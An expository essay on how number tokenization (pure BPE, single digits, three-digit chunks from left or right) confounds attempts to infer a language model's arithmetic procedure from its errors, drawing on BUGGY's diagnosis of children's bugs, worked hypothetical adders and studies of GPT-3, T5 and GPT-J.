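# Tokenization as a confound when inferring a language model's arithmetic algorithm from its errors

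## How numbers are split into tokens

Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of writing to predict how a text continues, can add and multiply without a calculator, though not always correctly. Researchers study the wrong answers to infer what procedure a model uses. Before the model processes any text, a separate program splits it into pieces called tokens, and a token may hold one, two or three digits of a number. A pattern in the errors can therefore come from where the numbers were split rather than from the arithmetic, which makes tokenization a confound (a second possible cause).

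### Tokens and what the model receives

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. A fixed program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns each one its number in a list called the vocabulary. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial, shows how this works for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The word "is" and the space before it together become token 318, "Tokenization" becomes tokens 30,642 and 1,634, and the number 127 becomes a single token.

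The model receives only these serial numbers. It looks up an embedding for each one, a long list of values adjusted during training, and computes with those. When 127 is a single token, the model can learn its digits and size only from the training texts in which that token appears. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) regard this as a root cause of arithmetic errors, because the embeddings of numbers such as 153 and 154 have no built-in relation to each other, and many numbers are too rare in the training text for the model to learn how they relate to others.

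The model also writes in tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Like people, it writes numbers with the largest place first. If its tokens hold up to three digits, it writes the answer to 8302080 + 3529456, which is 11831536, as 118, then 315, then 36. If they hold one digit each, it writes the answer in eight steps.

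### Byte-pair encoding

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a variant of it. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), the first study to compare ways of splitting numbers in OpenAI's models, describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The vocabulary starts as the set of single characters (strictly, single bytes).
2. The procedure counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a body of text.
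3. It adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token and merges that pair wherever it occurs in the text.
4. It repeats the count and the merge until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3.

To split a new text, the tokenizer starts again from single characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them.

As a toy example, suppose the whole text is "200 200 201 210". The most frequent pair is 2, 0, which occurs three times, so the first merge creates the token 20. The most frequent pair is then 20, 0, which occurs twice, so the second merge creates the token 200. If the procedure stops there, 200 is one token, 201 is two (20|1) and 210 is three (2|1|0). The numbers have the same length and differ by at most ten, but each is split into a different number of tokens, purely because of how often each string occurred in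 the text.

### Four ways to split 8302080

Pure BPE treats digits like any other characters. With the toy vocabulary above, 8302080 becomes 8|3|0|20|8|0, because the only digits its merges can join are the 2 and 0 in the middle. A real vocabulary, with tens of thousands of merges, would split it differently. A seven-digit string has 64 possible splits, since each of the six gaps between digits may or may not be a cut. Which one occurs depends on the text the tokenizer learned its merges from. GPT-3's vocabulary may even have a token for one of 710 and 711 but not the other. The blogger Beren found that the GPT-2 and GPT-3 tokenizer splits 2249 as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1.

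Single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token, so 8302080 becomes 8|3|0|2|0|8|0. A vocabulary of ten digit tokens covers all whole numbers, and each token always stands for exactly one decimal place. It produces longer sequences, though, with seven tokens here where the chunked schemes need three.

Left-to-right chunking groups digits in threes from the most significant end, and any leftover digits form the last token, so 8302080 becomes 830|208|0. Developers implement it with a rule that splits the text before any merging and allows at most three digits per piece. Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, counts 1,110 number tokens in such a vocabulary: 10 single digits, 100 two-digit strings and 1,000 three-digit strings, including those with leading zeros, such as 080. Singh and Strouse suspect that developers chose the scheme for compression, since it fits more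 numerical text into the same number of tokens.

The rule only sets an upper limit on the length of a digit group, though. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes tokenizers whose rule permits longer groups but whose vocabularies contain no token with two or more digits in a row. These tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so determining how a tokenizer splits numbers requires checking its vocabulary as well as its rule.

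With left-to-right chunks, a token's place value depends on the number's length. The chunk 830 stands for 8,300,000 in 8302080 and for 830,000 in 830208. This was a practical obstacle for *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator module into a Llama model. Which digits share a token is predictable when counting from the left, but when counting from the units digit it depends on the number's length.

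Right-to-left chunking groups digits in threes from the units end, as people do when they write commas, so 8302080 becomes 8|302|080. The last chunk always holds the hundreds, tens and units, the one before it holds the thousands, and so on. Only the first chunk varies in length. Left-to-right chunking can use the same vocabulary and produces the same number of tokens, but in Singh and Strouse's tests, switching direction alone changed how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added.

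### Which models use which scheme

Singh and Strouse's early-2024 table of popular models includes three of these schemes. Most models up to 2022 used pure BPE. Google's PaLM, Meta's first two Llama generations and Mistral split numbers into single digits, and with GPT-3.5, OpenAI switched to three-digit groups starting from the left. No model in the table grouped digits from the right.

Both replacements for pure BPE, three-digit groups and single digits, are still in use. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition in recent commercial models, confirms that GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose tokenizers OpenAI publishes, group digits in threes from the left. It also confirms that Google's open model Gemma 3 uses single digits. The evidence for later GPT-5 models is only indirect. The Docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a third-party package, lists all models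 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 under the same encoding as GPT-4o. Among models with downloadable weights, *Benford's Curse* (2025) found single-digit tokens in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 and multi-digit tokens in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

Models in the same family can split numbers differently. Llama 2 gives each digit its own token, while Llama 3 groups up to three digits together. OLMo used pure BPE in its first generation but not in its second. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured one token per digit in one of Microsoft's Phi models, while *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini put up to three digits in a token. An error analysis therefore has to specify the exact model version.

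### Token counts as evidence about a closed tokenizer

Anthropic and Google do not release the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini. Their APIs count the tokens in a text but, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) notes, do not return the vocabulary or the splits. Researchers have had to infer the splits from the counts.

Bie and colleagues sent numbers of increasing length to the token-counting service for Claude Opus 4.1. For a number of d digits, the count rose by d/3, rounded up, so one to three digits took one token and four to six took two. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, it rose by d. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore very probably splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, and Gemini 2.5 into single digits. The increase matters more than the total, because some tokenizers add a fixed number of extra tokens. For example, the Mistral and Phi models in *Categorical Perception in Large Language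 Model Hidden States* put a separate space token before a number, so 9 took two tokens and 10 took three.

Token counts cannot show whether a number is split into three-digit chunks from the left or from the right. The splits 830|208|0 and 8|302|080 both have three tokens, and both schemes give ⌈d/3⌉ tokens for a d-digit number. Adding digits one at a time does not help, because a fourth digit adds a token whether 1234 is split as 123|4 or 1|234. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tried this with two Claude models in September 2026, up to forty digits, and the count rose at digits 1, 4, 7 and so on to 40. The paper describes the grouping as running from the start of the number, but acknowledges that the split could change as the number grows. A software package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, reconstructs Claude's token counts with the opposite grouping, 12|345 for 12345,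 and its documentation notes that this choice does not affect the count.

Seeing a model's output one token at a time can show whether it groups digits from the left or the right. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and capped the length of the reply. With a limit of one token he got nothing back, with two he got "1", and with three he got "1000". The number was therefore written as 1|000, grouped from the right, after an extra token whose purpose he could not identify. Grouping from the left would have produced "100" first. javirandor's *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* uses a similar method, asking Claude 3 to repeat a text and observing the tokens as they arrive over the network. These tests show how the model writes numbers, not how its tokenizer splits the numbers it reads. The two should normally agree, because the model learned to write from text that its tokenizer had split,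 but the model could still write 1000 with different tokens.

Buckley's result is also from 2024, and Anthropic has changed the tokenizer since. According to the *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement, the updated tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured a factor of 1.46 against Opus 4.6 on one long prompt. *TokEval* rebuilt Claude's splitting rule from token counts and calls the result an approximation. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) had to revise its reconstruction after probing the service a second time. The direction in which the newest Claude models group digits is best treated as unknown.

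Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as splitting numbers into groups of three digits from the left, but does not explain how he established this. Bie and colleagues' counts suggest that Gemini 2.5 gives each digit its own token. Google may have changed the scheme between versions, or Buckley's entry may be wrong.

| Model and year | How it splits numbers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020), GPT-J and Gopher (2021), Chinchilla (2022) | pure BPE | Singh and Strouse |
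| PaLM (2022), Llama 1 and 2 (2023), Mistral (2023) | single digits | Singh and Strouse |
| GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) | threes from the left | Singh and Strouse |
| Claude 2.1 (2023), OLMo (2024) | pure BPE | Singh and Strouse |
| Claude 3 (2024) | threes from the right, judging by output | Buckley |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | threes from the left; not disclosed by Google | Buckley |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024) | threes from the left | Buckley; *IGC* |
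| Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 (2024) | single digits | *Benford's Curse* |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | several digits per token | *Benford's Curse* |
| Phi-4 (2024) | up to three digits per token | *LLM-as-Jev* |
| GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 (2025) | threes from the left | Bie and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | single digits | Bie and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | single digits, judging by counts | Bie and colleagues |
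| OpenAI's open-weight GPT models (2025) | up to three digits per token | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | threes, direction not disclosed | Bie and colleagues |
| Later GPT-5 models, to GPT-5.6 (2026) | threes from the left, if the listed encoding is right | Docs.rs |
| Two Claude models, tested September 2026 | threes, direction not disclosed | *Watermark Claims Under Test* |

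### Column addition and the interest in errors

Column addition lines up two numbers by place value and adds each column from right to left. When a column sums to more than 9, the adder writes the last digit of the sum and carries a 1 to the next column. A language model writes its answer from left to right. In 8302080 + 3529456, the thousands column sums to 11 and carries a 1 to the ten-thousands, so the model has to account for that carry before it has written the thousands digit.

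A wrong answer can reveal the method behind it, which a right answer rarely does. A pupil who says that 47 + 38 is 75 has probably forgotten to carry, and one who says 715 has probably written the two column sums side by side. Both would get 42 + 37 right. Singh and Strouse point out that cognitive scientists treat such regular errors as evidence of systematic processing. They likewise read GPT-3.5's regular errors as a sign of some underlying algorithm, and as evidence against the suggestion that the model loosely matches a problem to similar ones from its training. Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal workings of the commercial models in the table, so the models' answers are most of the available evidence. But a pupil works with the same columns of digits as the teacher who marks the sum, while GPT-5 receives 8302080 as the tokens 830, 208 and 0.

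## The argument from errors to an algorithm, and where tokenization enters it

Researchers who work back from a language model's wrong answers to its method rely on three premises:

1. The errors are regular. They fall on certain problems, at certain digits or on certain wrong values.
2. A candidate procedure, call it P, would produce errors with that regularity.
3. Rival explanations, such as guessing, memorized answers or a different procedure, would not.

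Researchers conclude that the model runs procedure P. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, and it depends on which explanations the researchers compared. If nobody thought of the right procedure, P may be chosen only because the alternatives were worse.

### Bugs in children's arithmetic

Researchers at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman developed this kind of diagnosis with schoolchildren in the 1970s. Their program, BUGGY, contained the steps of ordinary addition and subtraction and faulty versions of those steps, which they called bugs. When a bug replaced a correct step, the program gave the wrong answers that a pupil with the same misunderstanding would give.

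Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. The researchers thought so too, until they noticed how many 1s his answers contained. Whenever a column summed to more than 9, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and left out the units digit. For 2975 + 1828, which is 4803, he wrote 3191. From right to left, the columns sum to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. The same rule also explained mistakes in his multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 as 48 and wrote down the 4.

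Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, used the program to diagnose 1,300 pupils from about 20,000 test items. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, summarizes the results for a subtraction test given to fourth to sixth graders. About 40% of the pupils used essentially correct procedures, about 40% made systematic errors, and about 20% made errors that the program classified as random. The most common bug, which 107 pupils had, was to borrow from a 0 by changing it to a 9 without then borrowing from the next column, so 103 − 45 came out as 158 instead of 58. Another 54 always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller was on top, and got 145 for 253 − 118. Some of the 20% may have had bugs that the program did not contain.

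Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces them. That condition is weak on its own, since for any finite list of answers there is a program that simply prints it. Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that they described the bugs in the most open-ended language they could find, and that their catalogue was therefore an ad hoc theory. They also require that a bug attributed to a pupil generate the answers to an entire test, predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They set aside unsystematic errors as slips, in which a person does something without intending to.

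A rule can predict every digit of the observed answers and still be wrong if the test problems are too alike. Brown, Burton and colleagues also made BUGGY into a game in which teachers had to find a simulated pupil's bug. In one session, the pupil first answered 17 + 5 = 13. After trying 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, the teachers decided that when a column summed to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of that sum together. In 17 + 5, the units column sums to 12, so the pupil would write 1 + 2 = 3 there and keep the 1 in the tens column, making 13. The program then tested the teachers on 21 + 39. Their rule gave 51, but the pupil's answer was 15, and his answer to 51 + 1707 was 21. Adding up all the digits of both numbers produces all of these answers, and it gives the same results as the teachers' rule on the first three problems.

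### Missed carries in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, is an early application of the argument to a large language model. The researchers gave the model 2,000 random problems of each kind, with solved examples before each question. It correctly answered all of the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit additions and about a tenth of the five-digit additions.

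"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" then considered whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers. A search of the training data for the three-digit test problems, in two common formats, found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The paper also examined the wrong answers and found that the model had often failed to carry a 1. It took this as a sign that the model was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation" and had not memorized a table. The paper makes this point in one sentence, without counting the missed carries or any other kind of mistake, and without giving a rule that predicts which carries the model will miss. This is less evidence than Brown and VanLehn would have required before saying that a child had a bug.

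A missed carry is also weaker evidence against memorization than the sentence implies. A system that had memorized only the hundred sums of two single digits, and applied them column by column, would miss every carry. GPT-3 was not doing only this, because such a system would get 45% of random two-digit additions wrong and GPT-3 got none wrong. But that evidence comes from the problems GPT-3 answered correctly, and the missed carries alone are consistent with either memorization or computation.

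*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) concludes the opposite, that GPT-3 did not effectively learn arithmetic operations, because it could not extend its addition and subtraction to numbers of any length. But lower accuracy on longer numbers is not enough to decide between these conclusions. Accuracy would fall with length if a model used the correct procedure with a small chance of error at each step, and also if it had learned mostly short sums.

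The two papers interpret GPT-3's arithmetic differently, but it is also unclear what "not carrying a 1" means inside this model. GPT-3 used pure BPE, which gives many three-digit numbers their own token. A student who adds 248 and 137 but forgets to carry from the units column writes 375 instead of 385. If each of these four numbers has its own token, GPT-3 reads two number tokens and writes one, so an observer sees only that it produced 375 instead of 385. The model may have worked out the digits internally and lost a carry, or it may have reached a value ten too low in some other way.

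The same paper doesn't mention byte-pair encoding when it discusses sums, but does a few paragraphs later, for tasks in which GPT-3 had to unscramble the letters of a word. A token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model has to work out which letters its tokens contain. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey, attributes GPT-3's poor results on large numbers partly to the unpredictable way those numbers were split into tokens.

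### The unstated premise about units

The argument also assumes that the model works on the same units as P, though researchers rarely state this. If P is column addition, it works on single digits, whereas the model works on tokens, which may each contain three digits.

The premise can fail even with children. Brown, Burton and colleagues point out that a program could never diagnose a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s if its model of addition leaves out copying down the problem. Brown and VanLehn write that a theory of bugs has to settle, among other things, how to represent the page on which the problems appear. In one bug from the 1977 report, the pupil's only mistake is in the layout. He lines the numbers up from the left, so that in 185 − 13 the 1 stands under the 1 and the 3 under the 8, and he gets 55, the correct answer to 185 − 130. A language model can't choose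 the layout of its input, because the tokenizer fixes it beforehand.

Two hypothetical adders illustrate how errors depend on the unit of computation. Adder A groups digits in threes from the right and adds each pair of chunks correctly, but never carries from one chunk to the next. Adder B adds single digits and never carries.

For 4762 + 1583, which is 6345, adder A receives 4|762 and 1|583. It adds 762 and 583 to get 1345, writes 345 and drops the 1. It then adds 4 and 1 to get 5, so it answers 5345. Adder B adds one column at a time and keeps only the last digit of each sum. The units sum to 5, the tens to 14, the hundreds to 12 and the thousands to 5, so it answers 5245.

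Adder A correctly answers 5505 for 4120 + 1385, because 120 + 385 is 505 and no carry crosses between chunks. Adder B loses the carry from the tens and answers 5405.

| Problem | Correct answer | Columns that carry | Adder A | Adder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4120 + 1385 | 5505 | tens | 5505 | 5405 |
| 4700 + 1500 | 6200 | hundreds | 5200 | 5200 |
| 4168 + 1275 | 5443 | units, tens | 5443 | 5333 |
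| 4762 + 1583 | 6345 | tens, hundreds | 5345 | 5245 |

Adder A fails exactly when the last three digits of the two numbers sum to 1,000 or more, which happens in half of the problems. An observer who knows nothing about chunks and counts the columns that carry would miss this rule. To that observer, adder B looks consistent, because it fails on every problem with a carry, while adder A gets one problem with a single carry right and the other wrong, and does the same with two carries. Over random four-digit numbers, counting only carries out of the last three columns, adder A fails on none of the problems without a carry, 38% of those with one, 67% of those with two and all of those with three. The observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that A tries to carry and sometimes fails to, with each extra carry adding to the risk.

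So adder A would pass Brown and VanLehn's test for a bug if the observer tried a rule over chunks, because that rule would predict every digit of every wrong answer. An observer who tried only rules over digits would group adder A with the 20% of pupils whose errors looked random.

Real models pose the same difficulty. Singh and Strouse sorted GPT-3.5's addition problems by the number of digit carries, which they call a human notion of difficulty, and found no trend in accuracy. They found a strong pattern when they sorted the problems by answer length instead. When the answer was longer than both operands, nearly all of the model's answers were wrong at the fourth digit.

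Reading a model's output as text rather than tokens can mislead observers outside arithmetic too. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles and leave everything else alone, in over 11,000 trials. Sometimes the model returned the same word spelled with different tokens, such as "unbelievable" as un|bel|ievable where the input had a single token, so the tokens changed but the visible text did not. Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the model made what it treats as a genuine replacement. This is also an inference from errors to a procedure, and the output doesn't rule out another explanation. The models chose their tokens with some randomness, so one that simply failed to find a synonym could have written the old word in an unusual split.

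### Three roles of tokenization

Tokenization can interfere with the argument at different points, and the remedy depends on which.

Tokenization can change which problems are hard at test time without changing the model's procedure. Adders A and B follow the same rule, which is to add matching tokens without carrying between them. The rule behaves like A when numbers are split into three-digit chunks from the right, and like B when they are split into single digits. It can therefore solve 4120 + 1385 with three-digit chunks but not with single digits. An observer comparing two such models would find different errors and infer two procedures where there is one. The same thing can happen within a single model that uses pure BPE. GPT-3's tokenizer splits even neighbouring numbers in different places, so two sums that are equally hard on paper may be tokenized quite differently.

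Tokenization can also make different procedures produce the same errors. Imagine an adder D that works digit by digit and carries correctly everywhere except from the hundreds to the thousands. On four- and five-digit numbers, D gives the same answer as A to every problem, because the only carry D loses is the one that would cross A's chunk boundary. More problems of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish them. Splitting the same numbers differently might, because D's errors depend on decimal place and A's depend on where tokens meet. If 4762 and 1583 arrive as single digits, D still answers 5345, while A's rule, applied to the new tokens, gives 5245. A real model might not apply its rule to an unfamiliar split, so the test is less clean for real models than for these imaginary adders.

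Both of these are confounds in the ordinary sense, because the observer attributes an effect of the split to the procedure. In its third role, tokenization can shape which procedure the model learns during training. A model with single-digit tokens has only 100 pairs of digits to learn, but it must handle a possible carry at every column. A model with three-digit chunks can encounter up to a million pairs of full chunks, but carries pass between tokens only at every third column. The two models may well learn different procedures.

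*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* offers some evidence that the form of the numbers matters during training. A GPT-2 model trained on numbers broken down into their parts could add and subtract, while one trained without the breakdown did very poorly on four- and five-digit problems. Showing GPT-3 the same breakdown in its prompt, without further training, gave worse results than the original GPT-3 paper reported. Breaking numbers down changes the text as well as the tokens, so this is not a clean test of tokenization. Singh and Strouse, who call tokenization an inductive bias (a built-in leaning towards some solutions over others), wrote that the best experiment would train one model design on one dataset with several ways of splitting numbers. Researchers have since done this on a smaller scale.

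When tokenization shapes the algorithm a model learns, calling tokenization a confound is misleading. That algorithm still produces the errors, so an observer can correctly infer the algorithm from the errors. The observer would be mistaken, though, to attribute it to language models in general, or to the same model design trained with another tokenizer.

### Whether a rule over chunks is an algorithm

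One could object that errors following a model's token boundaries do reveal its algorithm, because they show that it computes on tokens, and Adder A's rule is as definite as any rule over digits. Singh and Strouse reason this way about GPT-3.5, even though its error pattern disappeared when they split the numbers from the right. Ayoobi and colleagues, discussing the same line of work, contrast reasoning that follows structure imposed by the tokenizer with reasoning that follows learned, abstract principles of computation. Adder A does not fit that contrast because it follows both the tokenizer's structure and a principle of computation.

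The objection is correct, and it means that errors caused by tokenization are still informative. But it supports a narrower conclusion than researchers usually want. Adder A, for example, can carry, since it gets 4168 + 1275 right although two columns carry. It adds chunks of three digits and drops the carry between them, and this description predicts every answer it gives. An observer is unlikely to arrive at that description without already knowing how the tokenizer splits numbers.

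Errors at chunk boundaries don't always come from a rule over chunks, either. Adder D is one exception. Another would be a model that runs column addition correctly but is a little less reliable whenever it starts a new token. Its errors would also cluster at the boundaries, but they would be closer to slips than to the results of a flawed rule. Brown and VanLehn's requirement that a bug predict the wrong digits helps distinguish the two, since a rule like A's determines the wrong value and a slip need not. Singh and Strouse's pattern meets that requirement only in part, because the position of the error was almost completely predictable but its size was close to random. That pattern is consistent with a definite procedure that reaches the fourth digit without the information it needs, but also with less orderly explanations.

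Errors also give no evidence about how a model performs steps that never fail. Adder A always gets 762 + 583 right within the chunk, writing 345. It could be adding columns and carrying, or looking the pair up in a table of a million memorized sums, and its answers would be the same. The GPT-3 researchers hoped that missed carries would show whether the model computes sums or remembers them. With three-digit tokens, errors between chunks can leave that question open for the sums within each chunk.

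Single-digit tokens remove this difficulty, but a model may still use more than one procedure. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied two-number addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that splits numbers into single digits. The researchers sorted problems by how many digits each number had and compared the algorithms the model used across these classes. They chose arithmetic because they expected a model that performs well to learn general rules, but they report that this one did not. If a model adds two-digit and six-digit numbers in different ways, errors pooled over both lengths may suggest a procedure that it uses for neither.

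## Inconsistent splits and errors that look like memorization

Singh and Strouse mapped every three-digit string in GPT-3's vocabulary and found tokens for nearly all multiples of ten but no clear pattern otherwise. For example, 710 has a token and 711 does not. Four-digit numbers are just as irregular, and the consecutive numbers 2249, 2250 and 2251 are tokenized in three different ways. A model that applies the same algorithm to all of them can get one sum right and the next one wrong, and its errors may look like gaps in a memorized table.

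### How one rule produces scattered errors

A hypothetical adder, E, follows the same rule on every problem. It adds the last token of one number to the last token of the other and carries 1 if the result has more digits than the longer of the two tokens. It then adds the first tokens, includes any carry, and writes the two results side by side.

For 2250 + 2250, E receives 22|50 twice. It adds 50 and 50 to get 100, writes 00 and carries 1. Then it adds 22, 22 and the carry to get 45, and answers 4500, which is correct. For 2249 + 2251, which is also 4500, E receives 2|249 and 225|1. It adds 249 and 1 to get 250, adds 2 and 225 to get 227, and answers 227250.

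| Sum | Tokens E receives | Correct answer | E's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2249 + 2249 | 2\|249 and 2\|249 | 4498 | 4498 |
| 2250 + 2250 | 22\|50 and 22\|50 | 4500 | 4500 |
| 2251 + 2251 | 225\|1 and 225\|1 | 4502 | 4502 |
| 2249 + 2250 | 2\|249 and 22\|50 | 4499 | 24299 |
| 2250 + 2251 | 22\|50 and 225\|1 | 4501 | 24751 |
| 2249 + 2251 | 2\|249 and 225\|1 | 4500 | 227250 |

E gets a sum right whenever the tokenizer splits both numbers in the same place. This would be hard to discover from the digits alone. The number of carries does not explain the errors, because E gets 2249 + 2250 wrong, and that is the only one of the six sums without a carry. The three sums that E gets right all add a number to itself, so an observer who sees only the digits might well conclude that E has memorized doubles and cannot add.

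A trained model would rarely give a six-digit answer to a sum of two four-digit numbers, because it learns from examples how to line up the tokens. But it has to learn this for each combination of splits. In GPT-3's tokenizer, a four-digit number can be a single token or be split as 1|3, 2|2, 3|1 or 1|2|1. Two such numbers therefore have 25 possible combinations, and the answer may be split in several ways too. If the model has learned some combinations better than others, its accuracy will vary between sums even when the column arithmetic is equally hard.

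Neighbouring numbers pose nearly the same problem to someone reading digits, but not to a model reading GPT-3's tokens. Round numbers are more likely to have their own tokens, so a model may handle them better for that reason alone. If it solves 710 + 145 but not 711 + 145, an observer might conclude that it has stored the first answer, since anyone who can work out one sum can work out the other, or that it has a loose set of shortcuts for familiar kinds of numbers. Both conclusions assume that the two sums are nearly the same problem for the model.

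Sometimes, though, the model may really have memorized the sums. When 54, 72 and 126 are single tokens, the model can learn the digits of each and compute with them, or it can memorize that 54 + 72 = 126. A large model could store the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100. Irregular tokens can therefore make memorization more likely, as well as making a model that computes look as if it memorizes.

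### Early evidence from GPT-3

In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist worked out how the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 splits every number from 0 to 9999 when a space precedes it, as is usual in text. All one- and two-digit numbers are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two. The first to be split is 362 (3|62), and the next are 381 and 382. The position of the split also varies. For example, 485 becomes 48|5 and 495 becomes 4|95. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0% are one token, 95.7% are two and 2.4% are three. The number 2500 is a single token, but 3500 is split as 35|00 and 4500 as 4|500.

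Spaces also affect how numbers are split. Without a space, every whole number up to 521 has its own token, so 485 is a single token in "485+362" but not always in "485 + 362". The model therefore receives different tokens for the same sum.

Longer numbers are split more often, and GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell with each extra digit. But longer sums also involve more carries and probably appear less often in training text, so this correlation does not show that the splits caused the errors. A better test would have compared three-digit sums whose operands were whole tokens with ones whose operands were split. nostalgebraist was also unsure whether the splits were to blame, because irregular numerals seemed to make arithmetic harder, but the same kind of chunking had seemed just as limiting for words, and GPT-3 handled words very well.

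Early users of GPT-3 found that it did arithmetic much better when they wrote long numbers with commas. This fits the tokenization explanation, because a comma every three digits forces a token boundary at each thousand, so the digit groups in both operands and the answer cover the same decimal places. The splits are still not fully regular, since a group such as 711 may take two tokens. Commas also change how familiar the text is to the model, and the users' reports do not separate this effect from that of the token boundaries.

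Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, found that separators can also reduce accuracy. They tested code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model for writing code, on 100 pairs of numbers at each length, with three solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed when they inserted commas or spaces between the digits, which should have made the splits regular. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized the usual format. They also point out that its tokenizer does not split numbers into digits, so any addition algorithm it had learned probably did not work digit by digit. If so, the separators made the input more regular, but the model's learned procedure could not use it. Accuracy on the comma version recovered considerably when the prompt showed each column sum and carry written out, though it stayed below the accuracy on ordinary numbers.

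### The same sums in seven written forms

GPT-3's users could change only the prompt, but Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained a model on the same task with the numbers written in different ways. They used a 220-million-parameter version of Google's language model T5, whose tokenizer, like GPT-3's, has tokens for some multi-digit strings and not others. For each way of writing the numbers, they trained the model on 1,000 addition problems, repeated this with five different training sets, and counted only exact matches as correct.

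| Form | How it writes 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decimal | 832 | barely learns 2 digits; zero from 5 digits |
| Spaces between digits | 8 3 2 | falls with length; zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores between digits | 8_3_2 | falls with length; zero at 15 digits |
| Spaces, padded to a fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| English words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; fails from 20 |
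| Digits with powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| Digits with scientific notation | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Nogueira and colleagues suggest that ordinary decimals failed because the tokenizer might split 132 as 1|32 but 232 as 23|2. The model then has to learn that a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two, which takes more examples. The comparison between 832 and 8 3 2 tests this most directly, but adding spaces both makes the splits consistent and reduces every token to a single digit, so either change could account for the gain. The last two forms also write out each digit's place value, so the model doesn't have to count digits to find it.

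With more data, the differences mostly disappeared. On 30-digit addition with 10 million training examples, the other forms exceeded 99.9% accuracy, while ordinary decimals still had an error rate of 2.1%, at least twenty times that of the other forms. Irregular splits had slowed learning without preventing it, and they left the model failing on occasional sums. An observer could easily mistake those errors for gaps in what the model had memorized.

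Even with consistent number formats, models did not always learn a general procedure. Nogueira and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to 15 digits, and the models scored zero on 20-digit numbers. A larger T5 trained on up to 30 digits began a 60-digit answer correctly, writing the place markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, but then skipped ten digits to 10e27. Every digit in that format has its own marker, so irregular splitting cannot explain the failure.

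### Frequency in the training data

A rival explanation for scattered errors is that models do better with numbers they have seen more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, so they could count how often each number occurred in it. They asked the model to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the first numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

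With 2 to 16 solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 71 to 78 percentage points for multiplication and 15 to 17 for addition. The model was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 24 and 23. When they measured frequency by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, the gaps grew to 83 to 90 points for multiplication and 22 to 31 for addition.

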